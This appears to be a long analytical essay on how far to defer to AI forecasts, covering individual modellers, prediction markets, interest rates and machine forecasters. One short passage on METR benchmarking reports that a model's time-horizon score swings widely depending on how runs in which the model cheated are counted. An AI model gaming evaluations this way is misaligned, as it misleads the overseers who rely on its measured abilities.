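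Steinhardt spotted the Hypermind mistake in advance. The median forecast there was 72.5%, and he estimated that combining the methods behind two existing models would already give 74.2%. A fact like this justifies departing from a crowd's forecast because anyone could have checked it without sharing his views on AI.

The XPT asked about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt used the August 2023 Metaculus forecast in place of the actual result, which favours forecasters who agree with Metaculus. That forecast gave a 7% chance that the MATH score would exceed his 95th percentile, a 15% chance that it would exceed that of the XPT's AI experts, and a 25% chance that it would exceed that of its superforecasters. His median was almost the same as the experts' (80.7% and 80%), so his advantage came from a longer upper tail. He attributed this to practice at calibration rather than better knowledge of AI.

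Steinhardt pointed out that he had only two results. A calibrated forecaster will see both outcomes land in the middle third of their distributions one time in nine, and a forecaster whose distributions are too wide will see it more often. His reasons were also only partly right. He had listed several possible improvements on MATH and guessed that some would happen, adding about 14 points in total. Most happened, and he estimated the actual gain at 18 points. He forgot that bigger models usually train on more data and that the next record-setting model might use less specialised training data than the last.

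His forecasts and the crowds' were not fully independent either. At least one XPT participant cited his blog's account of the 2021 miss as a warning not to underestimate progress.

### One wrong input in the biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a model, known as biological anchors, of when companies would be able to train AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how it works. GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, had taken about 10^23 calculations to train. Cotra made several guesses at how many calculations AGI would take, most of them drawn from biology. One was based on the computing capacity of a human brain, and the highest was 10^45, an estimate of all the calculations in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of the guesses, then estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow, meaning the amount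 of computation companies can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. From these she calculated how long it would take to get from GPT-3's level to AGI's, which gave a median date in the 2050s.

Critics mostly attacked the guesses about biology, but the extreme guesses roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the estimate. The larger mistake was in the growth rate of effective compute. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allowed AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both versions with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the measured figure was 10.7-fold. With the measured inputs, Davidson's version gives 2030.

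Most of the gap came from algorithms. The model assumed that their efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.3 each year, but Epoch AI measured a factor of about 3. The model was closer on raw computation, assuming roughly 2.8-fold growth when the measured figure was 3.6-fold. A simplified calculation separates the two errors. If AGI needs about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 did, the time in years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute.

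| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | about 2042 |
| Raw computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 17.9 | about 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | about 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | about 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes almost nine of the ten years of error. Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent the least time on that part. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She thought progress on a narrow, well-defined task probably overstated progress toward AGI, so she lengthened the halving time to about 32 months, which gives her 1.3-fold a year.

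With the paper's unadjusted 1.7-fold figure, the simplified calculation gives about 2038. So her adjustment made the forecast about four years later, and relying on the paper made it about five years later still. Later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks such as AlexNet's, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, than at the frontier.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, objected in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as yearly algorithmic progress. In the simplified version, if Cotra had let yearly progress fall anywhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, with equal chances on a logarithmic scale, and changed nothing else, about a third of the probability would have fallen before 2035. The published model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters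 now expect.

Cotra still compares fairly well with crowds. The machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 had a median of 2060 for machines that could do every task, later than the date her model gave in 2020. She also moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Because the model's inputs were public, Crox could replace the wrong ones, which nobody can do with a median of 738 people's guesses. But AGI hasn't arrived, so the corrected date of 2030 has only been shown to agree with current opinion. Only the measured growth rates have really been tested.

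### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published in Planned Obsolescence her forecasts for the end of the year. The table compares three of her medians with the latest figures.

| Quantity | In January | Cotra's median for December | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | about 5 hours | 24 hours | about a working week (November) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 174 (November) |
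| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | on track for over $200 billion without xAI (July) |

The revenue projection comes from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) and could still prove wrong. All three medians look too low. On the capabilities index, Cotra added roughly one year's growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points a year. The record in November was five points above her forecast, about four months of growth at that rate. Manifold's traders, whose median in March was about 172, came closer, but they had two more months of news.

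The time-horizon forecast had already begun to look doubtful in February, when METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March METR fixed a bug, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The new estimate was still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But METR's suite had 19 tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts. In March Cotra guessed in Planned Obsolescence that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

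That revision may have gone too far. In November, Faisal estimated the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours, a working week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 52 hours by the end of December. The January median would then be too low by a factor of 2.2, and the March guess too high by a factor of at least 1.9. Both comparisons are rough, because METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks and may measure a stronger model by year's end.

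The way cheating is scored could also affect which forecast looks right. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Judged on that model alone, a forecast of 24 hours could be too high or far too low.

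Cotra still did better than LEAP's panel on this measure. Her forecast of going from 5 hours to 24 in a year implied a doubling every 5.3 months. The panel's median forecast, made three months later, implied a doubling about every seven months. The actual doubling time was about 3.6 months. Cotra blamed her error on her rule of thumb of two doublings a year, and said the faster pace of 2025 hadn't come to mind.

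She also gave probabilities for events with no trend to extrapolate, including a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. By this she meant that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She did not lower this figure in March, although some forecasters had told her it was high. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The event will probably not happen this year, which is consistent with her 10% forecast.

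Cotra also listed five tasks that AI would probably still fail at by December, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing a paper, from scratch, that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September went well beyond that.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, a leading company fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) checked the scenario's many specific predictions for 2025.

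| Prediction | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The group estimated that progress on its numerical measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that speed, coding would be automated in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The scenario's revenue prediction was much closer than the AI Digest crowd's, which put the combined revenue of three companies at about half the true figure. But the scenario was written with about four more months of data, and its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too optimistic, as was the crowd's.

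The 65% depends on choices the group made after seeing the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first to stop those from dominating. Averaging the predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Actual progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on the group's original graph, which contained an error. A second grading later in 2026 put the overall speed at 70% to 90%, but it dropped several old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The group explained these decisions openly, though a neutral grader might have made different ones.

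In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's pace was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, though the scenario was not quite a forecast. The group's separate forecasts got later over 2025, then earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In that update, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

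Two changes by Kokotajlo show how sensitive such a model is to its inputs. He cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he also cut the 80% horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. Suppose the horizon is 1.5 hours, it grows at a steady rate, and a working year has 2,000 hours. The old settings require 12 doublings, which take about five and a half years, and the new ones require 10.4, which take about three and a half. In this simple version, then, two judgments prompted by a few months of news move the date about two years earlier. The group's full model also lets AI speed up research, so its dates are earlier and moved by less.

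### Anthropic's forecast and a 6% reply

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on their own for days or weeks. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to make the forecast testable by interpreting it to mean that such systems could fully automate AI research, do nearly all the remote work in most scientific fields for any given company, and do the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by July 2027, the forecast will have failed. Redwood put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%.

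Redwood also worked out which milestones to expect along the way. It shortened the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. On this timeline, by June 2026 AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a company's staff two weeks, and engineers would work almost three times as fast. By December, AI would fully automate research engineering.

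Progress has been well behind this path. Redwood suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon because tasks inside a company are messier than METR's. That reduces the November 2026 horizon from 40 hours to 20, a quarter of the two working weeks (80 hours) that the path required by June 2026. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks around June 2027, a year late.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested six models on Epoch AI's own office work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

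Redwood's 6% estimate looks sound so far, but one of the arguments for it does not. Redwood extrapolated METR's trend to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026. A model reached the 80% figure in May, and by November the 50% horizon was two and a half times what Redwood had projected. Redwood also expected that AI might make research engineers about twice as fast early in 2027. Newsroom America reported that a METR study in November 2026 had already found that AI might be doubling the speed of overall progress at Anthropic, which is a larger effect. Redwood was closer to the truth than Anthropic on automation but underestimated the trend.

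Mathematics is the part of Anthropic's description that has held up best. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems. LEAP's median expert had given AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, but the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came in autumn 2026. On mathematics, deferring to the company would have worked better than deferring to the panel.

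If the main forecast fails, the failure will be only weak evidence about Anthropic's judgment. Redwood gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. Failure would then be less than twice as likely on Redwood's view as on Anthropic's. Success would be much stronger evidence, since it is about eight times as likely on Anthropic's view. Redwood therefore asked for earlier predictions on which the two sides disagree. Amodei had made one, that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025 and essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood concluded that the first part hadn't come true. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote 80% of the company's code.

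### Whether anyone could have picked the winners

Cotra came third among the 421 people who forecast 2025 for AI Digest, even though she predicted $17 billion in revenue for the AI companies, when the actual figure was about $30 billion, and overestimated nearly every benchmark. Her rank doesn't show that other people should have deferred to her, because someone would have come third even by luck, and a ranking after the event can't separate luck from skill.

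The value of this result as a predictor depends on how much forecasters' accuracy persists. Third place out of 421 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with their accuracy in the next. If that held here, the best guess for Cotra's next placing would be around 22nd. But the Good Judgment Project scored people on far more questions than the survey's eleven, so luck mattered less there and the correlation for the survey is probably lower. With a correlation of 0.3, the best guess would be around 95th, which is better than average but no reason to prefer her forecast to the median.

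Cotra's case is stronger than an unknown winner's because respondents to Clarke's 2023 survey had already named her, along with themselves, as the person they deferred to most on AI timelines. If six people with that kind of reputation but no special skill had entered the AI Digest survey, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one finished in the top three. That is decent evidence of skill, although nobody has counted how many well-known forecasters took part and finished in the middle.

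People who expected human-level AI early and people who expected it late did about equally well on AI Digest's benchmark questions, so choosing forecasters by their timelines would not have helped.

People who publish forecasts are also a selected group. Steinhardt, Cotra and the AI Futures Project get attention partly because their forecasts were interesting or right, while thousands of researchers had private models that nobody recorded. If a hundred people each make a different bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true, about five will look prescient.

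### Judging one person's record

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel examined the track record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had begun saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's risk estimates any more than to those of other smart people who have spent a long time on the subject. It doesn't try to refute Yudkowsky's arguments.

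The two clearest examples are more than 20 years old. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also cites Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky described a small team whose key insight would let an AI on modest computers rewrite itself and rapidly transform the economy. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, which have mattered a great deal since. Garfinkel sees a pattern of dramatic, overconfident predictions by Yudkowsky.

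Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. A commenter on the LessWrong link-post of the review asked why anyone would knowingly publish a misleading sample. The objection is serious because a list of misses doesn't show how many predictions were made. A calibrated person who makes 40 predictions at 95% confidence will get about two wrong, whereas getting two wrong out of four at that confidence would be a terrible record. Readers of the review can't tell which case is closer to Yudkowsky's record. Garfinkel later wrote that he should either have defended his conclusion about deference more fully or presented the examples only as some evidence. He still thought that they showed a bias toward drama and overconfidence.

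The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record comes with entering a new field, and that people without a mixed record have mostly avoided making big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that original thinking and reliable probabilities are separate qualities, and that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

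Ngo also argued that the exact weight often matters little. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a project and everyone else puts them at 10%. Halving his figure to allow for overconfidence and giving it 30% of the weight yields 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%. The project then looks about twice as valuable as it would without his view, a difference that rarely decides whether to fund something so uncertain. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that extreme probabilities can change decisions far more. For someone 99.99% certain that AI will kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000, compared with more than half of worlds for someone who puts the risk below 50%.

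Ngo also points out that some people publish their independent impressions, while others publish a view that already includes everyone else's. Scoring them side by side will make the second group look better calibrated, even if they have added nothing of their own. People who then defer to whoever looks best calibrated will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others. A fair review of Yudkowsky would therefore need all his scoreable predictions from some period, and the forecasts that other people made at the time, but little of that exists. His bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad is one of the few cases where two such people put odds on the same event in advance.

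### How models go wrong, and how crowds do

When a model multiplies several quantities together, one bad input can make the result wrong even if the others are accurate. Cotra's careless guess about algorithms moved her model's date by almost nine years, and the smaller errors in her other inputs also happened to push the date later. In a crowd of hundreds, other people's guesses might have cancelled her error about algorithms.

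Individuals and crowds both tend to rely on old trends. LEAP's median implied a doubling time of about seven months, even though growth had been faster for two years, and Cotra's January forecast and Redwood's extrapolation were also too slow. Averaging all three would have helped very little, because they missed in the same direction. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a forecast that failed even sooner, about the length of task that models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the researchers had estimated that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes.

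Individuals also tend to change their views sharply in response to news. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin's video explaining why experts had moved to later dates was out of date almost as soon as he finished it. Large panels change their forecasts less, which protects them from overreacting but also makes them slow to update when the news justifies it.

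The most useful difference is that a modeller's mistakes can be traced. Crox found the faulty input, Cotra explained which rule of thumb had misled her, and the AI Futures Project found an error in its own graph. When a median is wrong, the forecasters may not know why. This advantage only helps researchers who write down their inputs, give each one a range, and work out which input changes the answer most. For biological anchors, that check would have identified the growth in effective compute, and the part of it that Cotra had researched least.

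### A test that would settle it

Of these cases, only Steinhardt's two benchmarks compare a fixed set of modellers with a crowd on the same day and the same questions. A proper test would choose the modellers before the questions open, using a rule that a researcher could have followed at the time, such as taking the ten best in last year's survey. Each would submit an independent impression and the inputs behind it. The organisers would score the inputs as well as the final answers, because growth in computing power or algorithmic efficiency can be checked every year, unlike the date of AGI.

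A less accurate modeller can still improve a combined forecast, so the comparison should test for this as well as for accuracy. The organisers could use half the questions to find the best weight for the modellers' forecasts when combined with the crowd's, then check whether that combination beats the crowd alone on the other half. If the best weight is near zero, researchers like these should defer to the crowd.

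AI Digest's second survey will offer a small version of this when its questions settle at the end of December 2026. Anyone with the data could then compare the median 2026 forecast of the ten most accurate forecasters of 2025 with everyone's median. If the ten did better, that would be suggestive but not decisive, because 2026 was another year of fast progress and people who are simply optimistic about AI will look skilled in every such year. Questions where the crowd's forecast was too high, as it was on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, can separate knowledge from optimism. A skilled forecaster should have been below the crowd on those and above it on revenue.

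## Market prices and machine forecasts

Traders lose money when they are wrong about AI, while survey respondents lose nothing and modellers usually lose only some reputation. Researchers can now also consult machine forecasters, AI systems that research a question and return a probability within minutes. Market prices or machine forecasts might deserve deference on questions where panels have done badly. The evidence for both is good on short-term questions with clear rules, but much weaker on questions about the future of AI.

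### From a price to a probability

In a typical prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 60 cents, someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and someone who thinks it is 50% likely expects to gain the same by selling. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so people read 60 cents as a 60% chance. That reading is reasonable when many people trade, trading costs little and the contract pays out soon.

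Few markets on AI meet all three conditions. In early 2022, a single trader moved a Manifold market on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 58% to 40%. When one person can move a price that far, the price reflects that person's opinion more than a crowd's.

Fees remove the incentive to correct small errors in market prices. If a platform keeps 10% of winnings and the true chance of an event is 50%, a trader who knows that chance can't profit at any price between about 47 and 53 cents.

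Long waits distort market prices more. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within five years, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Betting against it means buying a "no" contract that pays 97 cents on average in five years, which is worth about 80 cents today. If "yes" costs 10 cents, "no" costs 90, so the bet isn't worth making. The table gives the highest "yes" price that such a trader would not bet against.

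| Years until the contract pays | True chance | Highest "yes" price not worth betting against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7 cents |
| 5 | 3% | 20 cents |
| 10 | 3% | 34 cents |
| 20 | 3% | 56 cents |

Enthusiasts who buy "yes" because they like the idea can keep an unlikely event overpriced for years, since betting against them ties up money. Gamblers also tend to overpay for long shots. Paying interest on traders' stakes removes most of the problem. The trader who pushed the Olympiad market down to 40% thought the trade was a bargain but expected it mostly to tie up money, and someone replied that small interest-free loans could help. A researcher can learn little from a 15% price on a strange AI event in 2035 except that the event isn't close to certain.

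### Who pays for an informative price

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz describe a more basic limit in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would have no research to reflect. Prices can therefore only be partly informative, and people do research because they can profit from the errors that remain.

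The profit a trader could make from research gives a rough idea of how much of that research a price reflects. If a contract trades at 40 cents, and a month of work would show that the true chance is 60%, a trader who can buy 50,000 contracts before the price moves has an expected profit of $10,000. That is less than a month of a skilled researcher's time costs, so the price probably doesn't reflect what the work would show. A researcher who has already done the work for other reasons may well know more than the market. This advantage is smaller where traders can make more money, as with the shares of large companies.

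Machine forecasters lower the cost of research. Astral Codex Ten reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the founder of one start-up claimed its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. The founder said it could not do so again because the AI had already taken the easy money. If this is typical, mistakes in market prices that are easy to profit from are disappearing, and a market price in late 2026 may already include several machine forecasts.

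### Traders with inside information

Employees of AI companies know about unreleased models, and their trades could make a market price more accurate than any outside forecast. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on Polymarket, a large real-money market, and other platforms. OpenAI's policies forbid using such information for personal gain.

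The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on events at OpenAI since March 2023, mostly release dates. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 accounts with no history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a new account bet that he would return and made over $16,000. But new accounts also place large bets that lose, so the number of winning bets means little until someone counts the losing ones too.

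In the best-known criminal case, US authorities accuse a Google security engineer of using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). The alleged inside information wasn't about AI progress. The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

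Most lab staff presumably obey the rules, and some forecasters avoid questions on which they have inside knowledge. Neither group leaves a record, so nobody can say how much information is missing from prices. Such information can also become public in other ways. For example, Demis Hassabis said publicly that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, but most of LEAP's panellists gave his statement little weight.

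A sudden price rise shortly before an expected launch deserves more weight than an ordinary price, because someone with inside knowledge may be trading. This doesn't apply to a contract on AI in 2035, because no employee knows the outcome. Unlike outsiders, lab researchers may have good reason to ignore the market on their next model's scores, though they can't share that reason.

### One Olympiad, several probabilities

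In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. People had been forecasting an AI gold medal for almost four years.

| Source | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2021 to February 2022 | 8% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | the same | more than 16% |
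| Manifold | early 2022 | 58%, then 40% after one trader's bets |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Manifold | about 12 July 2025 | 45% |
| Polymarket | last trades | 0.1% |

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out his bet with Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano first thought this was out of reach. He raised his probability after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, because a gold sometimes takes only four solved problems and some years' problems suit a machine. He expected any success to come from a specialised theorem prover in a lucky year. He gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and that forecast held up, since neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem in 2025.

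Christiano proposed that anyone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, because Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of success and Christiano had given it 8%. If AI had failed, the same reasoning would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 1.1 (92% divided by 84%). Commenters thought a factor of two was too large because neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano mostly agreed.

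Manifold's early price of 40% was much closer to the outcome than any of the considered forecasts made around that time. This is not good evidence that the market had insight, since one trader could move the price 18 points and a 50% forecast would have been slightly closer.

The 45% in July 2025 is harder to excuse, because it came about a week before the announcements. By then a DeepMind system had reached silver level at the 2024 Olympiad, and AI companies had released models that reason at length before answering. The market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, suggests that much of the remaining doubt may have concerned the rules. Christiano, whose judgment could settle the market, had explained that the AI must exist before the contest, finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours and get no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report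 the best. DeepMind's silver-level system had needed up to three days for some problems. Traders therefore had to forecast whether an AI would meet the time limit and whether its company would be open about this, as well as whether it could solve the problems. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market settled as "yes" once Christiano confirmed the result.

Polymarket's contract was heading for the opposite result. Its title was about whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, and 929 traders traded about $1 million on it. But its rules required one of two bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, to show that an AI had won its challenge. The Grand Challenge required developers to make their system public before the contest, but OpenAI and Google kept theirs private. Neither body declared a winner. In the last trades, a "yes" cost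 a tenth of a cent, the price of a contract about to settle as "no".

Those traders were right about their contract, but someone who read the price as a forecast of AI's ability would have concluded that gold was almost impossible, even though AI had achieved it months earlier. Yudkowsky had noticed the same condition in 2021, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and restated his forecast as one about technical capability. A researcher can look for such conditions in any market by asking how the event could happen without the contract paying out, and then restate the forecast in the same way.

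### What interest rates and share prices imply

Financial markets are far larger than prediction markets, and economists have tried to read forecasts of AI from them. The best-known attempt is *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish. They argue that people who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. When people want to save less and borrow more, real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. A widespread belief that transformative AI is coming should therefore raise long-term rates, whether people expect it to go well or badly. In a 2023 essay, the same three economists concluded from the low rates at the time that markets were not pricing in such AI within about 30 years. They argued that if the markets were wrong, anyone who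 knew better could profit.

In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth rate of their consumption. With 1% impatience and 2% growth, the rate is 3%. If AI might raise growth to 30% a year starting in 20 years, the rate on a 30-year bond depends on how likely people think that is.

| Believed chance of 30% growth from year 20 | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
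|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A small chance that AI makes everyone rich barely changes the rate, because money is worth least to people in that world, so the bond's price depends mostly on the world where nothing unusual happens. A 10% chance that everyone dies in year 20 has about the same effect, raising the rate to 3.35%. A low rate is decent evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is nearly certain. But it hardly helps us tell whether they put the chance at 0% or 10%, since government borrowing and many other things can move rates by a third of a point.

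Critics have also questioned whether anyone could correct a mistaken rate. An investor who thinks the chance is 50% can bet against long-term bonds, which would lose almost half their value if other investors came to agree. But the bet pays only when others change their minds, and holding it for ten years is expensive. An investor who expects extinction could not collect if it happened. By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, prices would be slow to reflect such a belief even if it were well founded.

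A second objection is that people may not share the gains from AI equally. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs while making capital more valuable would want to save more now, which would push rates down. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term US yields fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Under Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's theory, these falls would mean that each release made investors less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction, but it is at least as likely that the simple theory leaves something out. A researcher can reasonably treat low rates as some evidence against very short timelines, but not as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

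Share prices are even further from a forecast of capabilities. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the US midterm elections would slow data centre construction (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). Six days later Epoch AI reported the record of 174 on its capabilities index, and before the end of the month an AI-assisted proof had settled the Riemann hypothesis.

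An AI company's share price can fall even if its models improve faster than anyone expected, because a share is a claim on the company's profits. Its price is roughly next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors demand and the growth they expect. If they demand 8% and expect 4% growth, a share costs 25 times its payout. If they lower the growth figure to 3.5%, it costs about 22 times its payout, a fall of 11%. Competition between AI companies could lower expected profit growth by that half a percentage point.

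### How accurate machine forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems against superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer distinguish several systems' scores from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which the institute regards as the better test of judgment.

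The claim rests on a test of whether the data could rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi AI they couldn't (p = 0.41), but a small real gap would probably have gone undetected. The superforecasters had also answered only once, in July 2024, and on different questions from those given to the newer systems. The institute adjusts for question difficulty to make the scores comparable, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

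Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. It also objects to the questions, since even some "market" questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are settled by looking up a data series. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments did find that teams beat individuals.

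The most important objection is that the machines may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and one older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 423,396 forecasts on settled market questions. On ForecastBench's index, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for multiple tests. The comparison is a little harsh on the forecasters, because the scoring uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price they had seen.

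Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and were about equally close. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so the parity finding holds up reasonably well for the best system. For most machines, though, nearly all the accuracy came from the market prices. Averaging in a forecast from one of these machines mostly counts the market twice. For example, if a researcher's forecast is 80, the market's is 60 and the machine's is 62, the average of all three is about 67, while the average of the researcher's and the market's is 70.

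Metaculus avoids this by hiding its professionals' forecasts from the bots. Its tournaments compare ten professionals with the ten best bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports average bot scores of −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did in the second quarter of 2025, and about 0.3% less in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone together.

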